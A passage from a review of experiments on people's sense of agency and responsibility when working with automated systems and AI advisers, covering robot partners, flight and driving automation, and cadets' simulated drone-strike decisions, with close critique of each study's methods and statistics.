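Le and colleagues explain the two results separately. They adopt the decision-difficulty account for the ratings. For binding, they suggest that Bobby gave people an extra option. Alone, a participant had to press to avoid the worst outcome, whereas with Bobby she could press or leave it to him. Having more options strengthened binding in Barlas and Obhi's experiment, so choosing to act when one could have waited might strengthen it too. They also suggest that people need to keep track of which actions are their own when somebody else could act. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not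 vary either factor, and Le and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the binding effect.

If thinking about a partner disrupts the act of choosing, as the decision-difficulty account claims, then binding, supposedly the measure closer to the action, should fall too. Le and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning the difficulty to conscious judgement and the extra option to an automatic process. But because these two processes work in opposite directions, the theory could have explained almost any result for binding.

 

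In these experiments, the ratings showed reduced agency but the binding scores did not. The two results are compatible if binding reflects the perceived link between an action and its immediate effect. A participant can perceive a clear link between her press and the green circle and still judge that she had less control over how many points she would lose.

### Acting together with a person or a machine

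Bobby and the participant never had to coordinate. Obhi and Hall (2011) studied pairs who seemed to produce an effect jointly. According to Sahaï and colleagues, the participant and an accomplice sat on either side of a curtain, each with a touchpad. A tone followed the participant's tap after 200 milliseconds. The participant believed that the accomplice could cause the tone by tapping first, but the participant always caused it. After each trial, the researchers told the participant at random that she had caused the tone, that the other person had, or that it was impossible to tell.

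Binding was the same even when participants were convinced that the other person had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall proposed that two people who share a task automatically form a "we" identity, so that each experiences agency over what either of them does. Sahaï and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that participants had tapped every time, so their motor systems had made the usual prediction regardless of what the participants believed afterwards. But they also describe work by Desantis and colleagues in which people who wrongly thought that an accomplice had triggered a tone showed less binding than people who knew they had triggered it themselves.

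When Obhi and Hall replaced the human partner with a computer, they found no binding, even when participants knew they had caused the tone. The simpler explanation does not easily account for this, because participants could still have used their own movement to predict the tone. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Sense of agency in joint action* that several studies with computer or robot partners found the same result, with binding disappearing for the person's own contribution as well as the machine's.

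Le and colleagues found stronger binding with an artificial partner, which seems to contradict this. But their participants always knew who had acted, whereas Obhi and Hall deliberately made this unclear. Bobby also had a face and an introduction designed to make him seem like an agent, and the two teams measured binding by different methods. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

The "we" identity has since developed into the idea of we-agency, in which a person's own sense of agency merges into the group's. In a weaker version, shared agency, a person feels both "I am doing this" and "we are doing this". Le Besnerais and colleagues recommend abandoning we-agency until there is evidence for it. Binding for a partner's action can't establish it, since a person might experience agency for herself and for her partner separately. People sometimes show binding when they merely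 watch someone else act, with no joint task. In a study where pairs made the same movements in synchrony, which should have blurred the line between them, ratings of one's own agency did not fall. Supporters also cite interviews with musicians about performing, but these may describe a loss of agency altogether, as the players felt they were submitting to the music.

Le Besnerais and colleagues propose instead that people have separate but linked senses of agency for themselves and their partner. Their main evidence is that both seem to vanish when a machine replaces the partner. This is a reasonable criticism of we-agency, but their own proposal depends heavily on binding. Binding may be a poor measure of whether a person feels she performed an action if it can disappear even when she knows she performed it.

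More recent work suggests that people's sense of agency when working with a machine depends on how they see it. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) found that people experienced joint agency with a robot when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent (*When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*). Brain recordings suggested that, in that case, people could predict the sensory effects of the robot's actions about as accurately as those of their own. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues used binding to study people's sense of agency over the actions of iCub, a humanoid robot, and found that it depended on how humanlike and intentional the robot seemed (*Human‑likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*). Le and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pascolini and colleagues as further evidence that attributing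 intentions to a robot affects the sense of agency, but in their own data, a general tendency to see machines as humanlike predicted neither control ratings nor binding.

Perceived intention seems to have different effects in different tasks. In the balloon game, it may lower people's ratings of their own control, whereas in a joint action it may help them feel that they and the robot are acting together. This fits Silver and colleagues' view that cooperation is what matters, but the two kinds of study measure different things. Someone can feel strongly that "we did it" and still rate her own control lower than if she had acted alone.

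## Supervising an autopilot: agency at rising levels of automation

Unlike Cozmo or Bobby, an autopilot takes over the same part of the task every time, so the person doesn't have to guess whether it will act. A level of automation specifies which steps the machine performs and which the person does. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a well-known scale of these levels, from full manual control to a computer that acts without consulting anyone.

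In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) compared four levels of automation in a simulated flight. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA but had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They followed their aircraft on a screen until another one appeared on its path, which the software marked with a red circle. Avoiding it took three further steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it.

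| Level | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Software | Software | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| Full automation | Software | Software | Software | Software |

A green light and a short sound marked the moment of engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated the delay between their button press and this message. Under full automation they did not press a button, so they estimated the delay from the green light. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

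With each step up in automation, time estimates grew longer and ratings fell. Once other factors were accounted for, the level of automation explained about 69% of the remaining variation in the estimates and 79% in the ratings. These effects are very large, but they come from 13 people who judged each delay only three times per level.

Suppose another aircraft appears ahead. Under full operator control, the participant studies the traffic, decides how far to turn, enters the heading with a wheel and presses a button. Under automatic decision, the display shows her a heading that avoids the conflict, and she enters it and presses the button. The only difference is that she no longer decides where to fly. Yet she estimates the same delay to be longer, even though it starts after that decision has been made. At the next level of automation, she no longer turns the wheel either, and under full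 automation she no longer presses the button.

Berberian and colleagues conclude that selecting and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does later comparing the intended outcome with the actual one. This agrees with Barlas and Obhi's finding that binding weakens when people have fewer buttons to choose from. Better results under automation probably don't explain the longer estimates. People usually show stronger binding after good outcomes, so binding should have increased if the software's headings succeeded more often than the participants' own.

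The last step is harder to interpret than the others because it changed the event from which participants timed the delay. In addition, the estimates varied reliably with automation only at the two longer delays, whereas binding in the original clock experiment faded as the delay grew. Berberian and colleagues suggest that people bind actions to effects over whatever delay is normal for the task, but they did not test this.

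They also found an average correlation of −0.84 between each participant's estimates and ratings across the four levels, and they present this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation rests on four points, and both measures changed steadily as automation increased. Any two things that change steadily with automation would correlate in this way, including a participant's rating and the number of times she moved her hand. The result doesn't show that binding tracks the feeling of control when the level of automation stays the same.

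### A gradual decline or a threshold?

The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the estimates as lengthening gradually. The four levels are clearly ordered, but the steps between them can't be measured in a common unit. Drivers may lose much more control when they stop making the decisions than when they stop steering, so the results can't show whether agency falls evenly or in jumps.

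A computer-mouse experiment from the same year seemed to find a jump. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues asked 24 people to move a pointer to one of two targets and click it. A tone sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the click, and participants estimated the delay. An algorithm helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearest target. With mild or medium help, the pull worked only while the person was moving the mouse, but with high help the pointer travelled to the target even if the person stopped.

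In the experiment by Coyle and colleagues, participants underestimated the delay by about 17 milliseconds without help and 16 with mild help, then overestimated it by 10 with medium help and 5 with high help. Between neighbouring levels, only the change from mild to medium was significant, although the team had expected agency to fall with each increase in help. Comments after each block indicated that participants had noticed even the mild help, so a failure to notice it does not explain why they kept their sense of agency.

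Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a tipping point without reducing agency. The evidence is thin, because the overall difference between the four levels only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05) and the jump at the tipping point was only 26 milliseconds. In their other experiment, binding was 43 milliseconds when people pressed a button and 109 milliseconds when they tapped their own arm, although both actions gave them full control over the tone. The two experiments used different timing methods, but the comparison suggests that a change in physical sensation can affect binding at least as much as a computer's help does.

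Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the machine's contribution more finely and asked for ratings. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. At 33% automation, the computer reduced the distance between cursor and centre by 33%, and at −33% it increased the distance by the same proportion. The researchers did not tell participants that the computer was doing this. The cursor disappeared if someone stopped moving it for more than a second, so people had to keep steering even when the joystick had no effect.

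| Automation | Feeling of control, compared with no automation | Rated performance, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | No reliable difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| Full | Lower | Higher |

A little help therefore made people feel more in control, and they felt less in control than when steering manually only when the computer corrected more than 90% of the error. Ratings were clearly lower at 95% than at 90%, by about 0.7 standard deviations, so this drop is better established than the one in the mouse experiment. Ueda and colleagues warn that the turning point may differ for other tools and tasks. A tanker, for example, responds so slowly to its controls that a helmsman might not notice the machine's contribution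 until it was even larger.

The same level of automation can also affect people differently depending on what else they are doing. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, divided 180 people into three groups. One group triggered a tone by pressing a key whenever they liked, another pressed the key when the computer prompted them, and for the third the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone. On average they made it 29 milliseconds too short when they acted unprompted, 31 too long when prompted, and 84 too long when the computer acted.

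Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The heavier memory load made no reliable difference to people who acted unprompted or only watched. Among those who responded to a prompt, the average error rose from 2 milliseconds with two letters to 61 with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task competed with the key press for limited mental resources. In *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), which used shorter delays, the same researchers report that binding was strongest when both automation and workload were low.

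They recommend that a machine give its instructions about two seconds before the person has to act. This does not follow from their results, because they varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not the delay between the prompt and the key press.

In these results, agency does not decline at a fixed rate as automation increases. Binding can weaken with each whole step of a task that the machine takes over, as in the flight simulation. But if the machine subtly corrects a movement the person is still making, control ratings can stay high until the correction is nearly complete.

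### Choice, movement or prediction

Participants lost something different in each of these experiments. In the flight simulation, the first increase in automation removed a choice, but participants still made every movement. In the mouse experiment, people always chose and clicked the target, but the pointer stopped matching their hand movements. In the key-press experiment, participants never had a choice of action, but when the computer prompted them to press, they lost the initiative and their estimates grew by about 60 milliseconds. Neither the loss of choice nor the loss of movement can therefore fully explain the reduced sense of agency.

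Prediction explains the mouse and joystick results well. With 33% automation, the cursor still goes roughly where the person steers it. At 95%, it follows the target almost perfectly even when the person steers poorly, so it no longer moves as they expect. In a later analysis, Ueda and colleagues found that people rated their control lower when the visible cursor was further from where they had steered it. But prediction alone doesn't explain why mild help raised the ratings, since that help also moved the cursor away from where people had steered it.

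People seem to take credit for good results as well. In earlier work by Wen and colleagues, participants playing a game with delayed controls reported more control when a computer ignored their wrong key presses than when it obeyed every press. Another group found that assistance could raise control ratings even when people knew about it. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan with a similar result. When people missed a target, binding weakened as the computer took over more of the joystick movement, but it did not follow that pattern when they hit the target.

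No single mechanism explains all of these findings. An operator can lose her sense of agency because she no longer decides, because the machine's movements stop matching hers, or because she acts only when it prompts her. Succeeding at the task can offset some of the loss. The flight simulation can't show how much each of these factors matters, because automation removed the participant's steps in a fixed order. A clearer test would have some people choose a heading for the software to enter, and others enter and engage a heading the software had chosen.

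### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who mostly supervise a machine often perform badly when it fails. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, because the person is no longer part of the cycle of observing, deciding and correcting that keeps the system on course. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) says such operators have trouble noticing errors, understanding what the system is doing and working out how to respond. Ueda and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of the danger.

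When operators are slow or unable to take over from automation, the usual explanations are reduced vigilance, too much confidence in the machine and a poor grasp of the situation. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, added a link between automation and the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe loss of agency as a potential mediator. On this view, automation weakens the operator's sense of agency, so she becomes less involved in the task and then slower or less able to take over.

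The evidence that a reduced sense of agency makes operators miss faults is indirect. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid more attention to events they controlled than to those they didn't, and remembered things better when they had felt agency over them. Brain responses associated with error monitoring were also weaker when agency was reduced. These findings make it plausible that an operator who feels little agency will miss a fault, but they don't show it, because noticing a dot on a laboratory screen is a different task from recovering an aircraft.

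Studies of driving show the performance problem more directly. Pagliari and colleagues describe one in which drivers using cruise control took significantly longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. In another, reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but drivers still failed to prevent a crash. Both results could occur without drivers losing their sense of agency. A driver whose foot is off the pedals will brake later however much in control she feels, and one who trusts the car may wait for it to steer away.

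Automation's harm to human performance and its effect on the sense of agency tend to grow together. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, a study of moral decisions made with machine advice, cite evidence that imperfect systems tend to harm human performance more at higher levels of autonomy. But automation could cause the two problems separately. It gives people less practice and less information about the system's state, which could harm their performance, and less to do that they could experience as their own action, which could reduce their sense of agency.

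Few experiments have measured agency and performance together. Berberian and colleagues left performance for future research, and Coyle and colleagues were not primarily interested in how fast people hit the targets. Zanatto and colleagues scored only the memory task. Ueda and colleagues asked people to rate their performance, but the computer contributed to the performance they saw. In the published examples, people's joystick movements strayed further from the target as automation increased, even at levels where the average control rating was no lower than under manual control. An operator's feeling of control may therefore be a poor guide to whether her own steering is getting worse.

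Newer driving studies come closer to the situation of supervising an autopilot. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator whose automated steering sometimes failed without warning. They compared haptic shared control, in which driver and machine steer together through forces on the wheel, with traded control, in which one hands over to the other, and recorded how people drove and how they perceived their control. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) concerns cars that drive themselves under some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. It examines how these transitions affect 33 participants' sense of agency, as well as perceived danger, trust and agreement with the car's decision to hand over.

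A correlation between a low sense of agency and slow takeover wouldn't establish that one causes the other. To test for causation, researchers would need to strengthen the driver's sense of agency without giving her more control or information, and then see whether she recovers faster from a failure.

### Displays, choices and illusions of control

One proposed remedy is to show operators what the machine is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues reasoned that this could restore operators' sense of control and make them more willing to accept the system's actions. They designed two experiments to test whether acceptance, sense of control and performance would rise together.

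Another possibility is to show people how confident the machine is. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022) used an obstacle-avoidance task in which participants either chose the direction themselves or had no choice. In some conditions, participants saw how confident the system was in the direction to take. Displaying that confidence strengthened their sense of agency, made them more confident in the decision and improved their performance. Participants also viewed systems that displayed it more favourably.

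Agency, confidence and performance were all better when the system made the decision than when people chose for themselves, which Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute to the lower mental load. In the flight simulation, by contrast, losing the choice of heading weakened agency. The results may differ because choosing was harder in the obstacle task, and people can feel less control after a difficult decision. Designers therefore can't assume that handing a decision back to the operator will make her feel more in control.

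The confidence display is the more promising remedy, but it doesn't show whether agency improves performance. Participants could perform better just because knowing that the system is unsure gives them useful information about the obstacle ahead. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* extends this research to how the reliability of the assistance affects the sense of control.

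A system can also make people feel more in control without giving them more control. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more agency over an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. Pagliari and colleagues think such illusions might keep operators engaged, but that designers would have to weigh this benefit against the ethical problems of deceiving them. The illusion is also a practical risk, because an operator who wrongly believes her commands are working has less reason to suspect that the machine has stopped responding to them.

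## Deciding on machine advice: cadets in a simulated drone strike

Some automated systems only advise the person doing the work. That person can refuse the advice, unlike someone under orders. She also makes the choice and presses the button herself, which the supervisor of an autopilot does not. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a form of automation bias that researchers call an error of commission.

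People may defer to a machine because they think it is more accurate, because following it saves effort, or because it lets them move some responsibility onto the machine. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, attribute automation bias mainly to the mind's habit of saving energy. They use a separate term, "moral buffering", for making decisions in a way that reduces one's own guilt or shame.

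These explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who trusts the adviser's accuracy should follow it more when it seems competent and when she is unsure of her own answer. Someone who is saving effort should follow it more when checking is laborious, and should look at less evidence. Someone who wants to shift responsibility to the adviser should follow it more when a mistake would trouble her, even if she thinks it is no better than she is. A lower responsibility rating doesn't prove this last motive because, as with orders, it may be an accurate judgement about who decided.

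### A radar screen and a decision to fire

Salatino and colleagues tested 31 third- and fourth-year cadets at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, all familiar with the basics of the law of armed conflict. Each cadet played a drone operator watching a radar screen divided into a grid of 50 by 50 cells. One hundred grey cells each represented a group of ten allied soldiers. On two thirds of trials, a white cell marked an enemy, and the cadet had to decide whether to attack.

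An enemy that was not attacked would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies. Allies in the ring of cells next to the enemy had a 50% chance of dying, and the risk fell by ten percentage points with each ring, down to 10% in the fifth. On the morally difficult trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies were within these five rings. On the easy trials, there was either no enemy or no ally close enough to be at risk.

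If 20 allies are in the third ring, where the risk is 30%, an attack would kill six of them on average. Five people would die without an attack, so holding fire is the better choice by this count. If the same 20 allies were one ring further out, an attack would kill four on average and would be the better choice.

Every cadet worked with three levels of help, in separate blocks. At the lowest level, clicking on the enemy outlined the danger zone in blue. At the middle level, a scale from yellow to red also showed the risk to allies. At the highest level, the system replaced the scale with a recommendation to attack or not, always favouring the option with the lower expected losses. The cadets did not know how it reached its recommendations. After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

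| Help | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 84 | 94.1% |
| Outline and risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Outline and recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

The level of help had a large effect on felt responsibility (partial eta squared of 0.36). But the 25-point drop was only about an eighth of the 200-point scale, and cadets with a recommendation still rated themselves well above the midpoint. In the coercion experiments, orders lowered ratings by about half the range.

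About half of the drop had already occurred with the risk scale. The scale recommended nothing, so displacement onto an adviser can't explain that part. Perhaps the cadets felt that the display had made part of the decision by weighing the risk for them. Ratings with the scale and with the recommendation did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.065), so it is unclear how much the recommendation added to the drop.

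The cadets attacked on 54% of the difficult trials, and the rate did not vary significantly with the level of help. However, the attack rate could hardly have revealed any deference, because a cadet who followed every recommendation would also have attacked about half the time. Across the 15 combinations of allies and risk, attacking had the lower expected losses in seven, holding fire did in seven, and the two tied in one.

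Salatino and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude from the share of lowest-loss choices that the system's input significantly changed moral choices. Cadets made more of these choices with the recommendation than with the risk scale, but not reliably more than with the outline alone (*p* = 0.089). The percentages also include the easy trials, where hardly anyone went wrong, and the effect of help did not differ significantly between easy and difficult trials.

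The experiment can detect a change in felt responsibility but not whether that change led anyone to defer to the machine. Because the advice was always right by the lowest-loss rule, a cadet who calculated the losses herself would have made the same choice as one who trusted the machine. Response times are a weak test of whether cadets were saving effort. Cadets were no faster overall with more help, and help affected their speed only when no enemy was on the screen.

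### An aggressive and a conservative adviser

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same team had cadets play drone operators with no AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" AI. A consistently biased adviser should push the attack rate one way, so this design can reveal an influence that balanced advice would hide. The AI's input did influence decisions on the morally difficult trials.

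Cadets felt less responsible with both the aggressive and the conservative AI. If they had only wanted to share responsibility for killing, their ratings should have fallen mainly with the aggressive one, because a conservative adviser would have been less useful for that. But in the first version of the task, holding fire cost five lives, and a cadet might have been glad to share responsibility for those deaths too.

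The study also found stronger implicit agency on morally difficult trials than on easy ones, a difference that is not an effect of the AI. The first version had found the opposite: cadets underestimated the delay between their key press and a tone by 119 milliseconds on difficult trials and by about 146 on easy ones, which indicates weaker binding when the choice was hard. The level of help made no difference to binding. Because such similar tasks gave contradictory results, it is too early to say that moral difficulty affects implicit agency in either direction.

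### Four seconds to decide

Time pressure might make people rely more on an adviser, because they have less time to work out the answer themselves. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 36 cadets and officers. The new scenarios put civilians and infrastructure at risk as well as allies. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation. They then saw a picture of the good or bad outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale as before.

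Average responsibility was 75 without the AI and 69 with it (partial eta squared of 0.25). It was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds (partial eta squared of 0.18). The AI's effect is much smaller than the 25 points in the first version, perhaps because participants now rated each decision separately, after seeing its outcome. A rating for a whole block may depend more on a person's general view of the machine's role.

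Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure support the idea that people rely more on automation when hurried. But greater reliance should also affect decisions, and the only effect on attacks they report is from the type of scenario. A simpler explanation is that people feel less responsible for a choice they had no time to consider, whoever advised them.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a very similar experiment that may share participants with this one, tests reliance more directly because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. If participants had been deferring mainly to save effort, they should have deferred more when they had only four seconds to think. The AI again lowered felt responsibility,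 especially under time pressure, yet participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake, so deference and reduced responsibility don't always go together.

### An adviser that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people an adviser whose opinion was worthless. Participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence.

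A robot then agreed or disagreed with her at random, whether or not she was right. She could keep or reverse her judgement, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told her that the decisions were hers. Participants were also reminded that mistakes could kill children. Nobody told them during the task which of their answers were right.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of one. In the second, 423 people worked online with one of three virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they were.

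| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates cover both right and wrong judgements. The first experiment's figures allow an estimate of how often people gave up a correct one. If they were initially right on 72.1% of the trials with disagreement, the fall to 53.8% means they went from right to wrong on about 38% of those trials and from wrong to right on about 20%. They would therefore have reversed about 53% of their correct judgements and 72% of their wrong ones.

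The same calculation for the second experiment gives reversal rates of about 70% for correct judgements and 62% for wrong ones. This conflicts with the researchers' statistical model, in which people were less likely to reverse a correct judgement than a wrong one, so the estimate is unreliable. But accuracy clearly fell in both experiments.

Most of the evidence suggests that people reversed their answers because they trusted the robot's accuracy. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who reversed. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse. In the second, participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It usually makes sense to switch if you believe the robot is better at the task, so their mistake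 was in their estimate of its ability, which they had little opportunity to correct.

However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, so those who had repeatedly followed its advice may have rated it higher partly to justify deferring to it.

Saving effort is a less likely explanation. When the robot spoke, participants had already made a judgement and the symbol was no longer on display, so they had no laborious check to avoid. Still, accepting the robot's view may have been easier than trying again to recall a symbol they were unsure about.

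The results provide little evidence about whether people shifted responsibility to the robot. Participants were more reluctant to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that the thought of killing still troubled them. In the second experiment, the reversal rate ranged only from 65% for the least humanlike robot to 69% for one of the more talkative ones, although a more humanlike robot might be easier to blame. To test moral buffering, the researchers would have needed to vary how accountable participants were for the deaths.

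### Cadets, civilians and unidentified aircraft

Holbrook and colleagues tested students and members of the public, who might defer to machine advice more than soldiers do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, but the civilians took it in 2022.

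Participants checked an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide to decide, usually within seconds, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested. On the easier trials, participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft themselves.

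In easy trials with an AI, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. These percentages are out of all these trials, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and several other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice on about 45% of all easy trials with an AI, and interpret this as equal aversion to algorithms. But only about half of the recommendations were correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to accept. The count almost certainly includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

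West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may have improved their judgement, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice trials right, whereas the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. A civilian who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by listening to someone else. Adjusting statistically for practice scores helps, but five trials are a rough measure of skill. Chatbots became common in the three years between the surveys, which could also explain the difference.

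This design is best suited to detecting trust in an adviser's accuracy, because it varied what people knew about the adviser's testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% versus 4.6%), and about equally often for an AI and a human. Among the civilians, neither distinction made a reliable difference. The experiment did not isolate the effect of how much effort a check took, and misidentifying an aircraft had no consequences that would give anyone a strong reason to shift responsibility.

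### Three months with a robot adviser

People might treat an adviser differently once they know it well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

At the end, each cadet chose among five options in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would cause six million deaths, and doing the reverse would cause four million. The other three options were compromises between these extremes. After the cadet made a first choice, the adviser recommended in writing that total deaths be minimised, and the cadet chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

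The first piece of advice changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again after the opposite advice. The similar rates for robot and human advisers are consistent with equal influence, but with groups this small, the true difference could be as much as 25 percentage points in either direction. Wolff's dissertation, which used several sacrificial dilemmas, also found that advice from an AI and from a human had comparable effects. In that work, however, advice to follow moral rules reliably changed choices, while advice to maximise the overall good had little effect.

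Tossell and colleagues asked the cadets to explain their choices, which gives some evidence about why they changed them. After the first advice, 49% mentioned reducing total deaths and 18% mentioned trust in the adviser. No more than 8% at either stage said they were simply doing as the adviser recommended. Some cadets advised by a robot doubted that it was qualified to give moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

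These answers suggest that the cadets may not have been deferring. Advice that comes with a reason can change someone's mind because she finds the reason convincing, regardless of who gives it. "Minimise total deaths" and "minimise civilian deaths" draw attention to different considerations, and a cadet might have moved just as far after reading the same words in a textbook. The experiment had no group that received the arguments without an adviser. All the cadets also got the advice in the same order, and 16 of the 30 who moved after the first advice ended up back at their original answer, so the second shift may partly have been a return to their original view.

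The cadets' explanations could reveal trust or a deliberate wish to hand over the decision only if the cadets noticed these motives and were willing to admit them. Moral buffering is unlikely to appear in such answers because it works best on people who don't recognise it. Following the machine's advice would also have saved little effort, since the options already listed the number of deaths.

### Labels that changed nothing

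In the Australian Army study, advice had no significant influence. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy clips they had filmed of actors in possible threat scenarios. In one series, an unknown person came out of a cabin and approached a soldier. The person wore military or civilian clothes and held a rifle or a camera. Participants moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

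Some clips had text labels like those produced by vision AI, software that detects and names objects in a picture. Some of the labels were wrong. For each clip, the researchers had decided in advance which choice fitted Australia's rules of engagement. Wrong labels did not significantly worsen participants' choices, and correct ones did not significantly improve them.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they see. That fits the trust explanation, because a trainee who can see a camera doesn't need a label, whereas Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory to go on. But the two experiments also differed in what the machine offered. A label names an object and leaves the decision to shoot to the person, so it is harder for her to blame the machine for that decision than if it had given a recommendation.

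The design can show whether people act on a machine's errors, but if they don't, it can't test what would lead them to do so. A null result in easy scenarios also doesn't show what people would do with a blurred image, where trust and the wish to save effort would both have more room to affect the decision.

### Testing for moved responsibility

None of these experiments shows that people followed a machine in order to feel less responsible. The radar tasks found lower responsibility ratings, and other studies found deference, but to link the two, researchers would need to vary the motive. For example, they could give all participants the same adviser, with a known accuracy of 70%, and evidence that is equally easy to check. They could tell half the participants that they would have to explain any deaths to a review board, and the other half that the board would question the system's designers.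 If people followed the machine more only because it could be blamed, the two groups should differ in how often they follow it.

Some evidence for the motive comes from people who could choose whether to involve a machine. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person, and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. People with stronger concern for others, who presumably had more guilt to avoid, involved it more often than selfish people did. People who assigned the AI more responsibility also involved it more often, but this is a correlation, and some may have blamed the AI only after using it. The situation also differs from the cadets' because these participants could let the AI act for them, whereas a cadet with an adviser has to carry out the strike herself.

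## Handing a dishonest task to a machine: the die-roll experiments

People who take a machine's advice still have to act on it themselves, but people who delegate a task to a machine only give an instruction. They can therefore profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Economists often measure this kind of dishonesty with die rolls.

In a common version of the task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that amount in money. If she rolls a 2 and reports a 6, nobody can prove that she lied, because honest people also report a 6 one time in six. But over a large group, honest reports average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average reveals cheating. Suppose a group averages 4.5 and everyone either tells the truth or always claims a 6. Always claiming a 6 raises a person's expected report by 2.5 points, so 40% of the group must be cheating to raise the average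 by one point.

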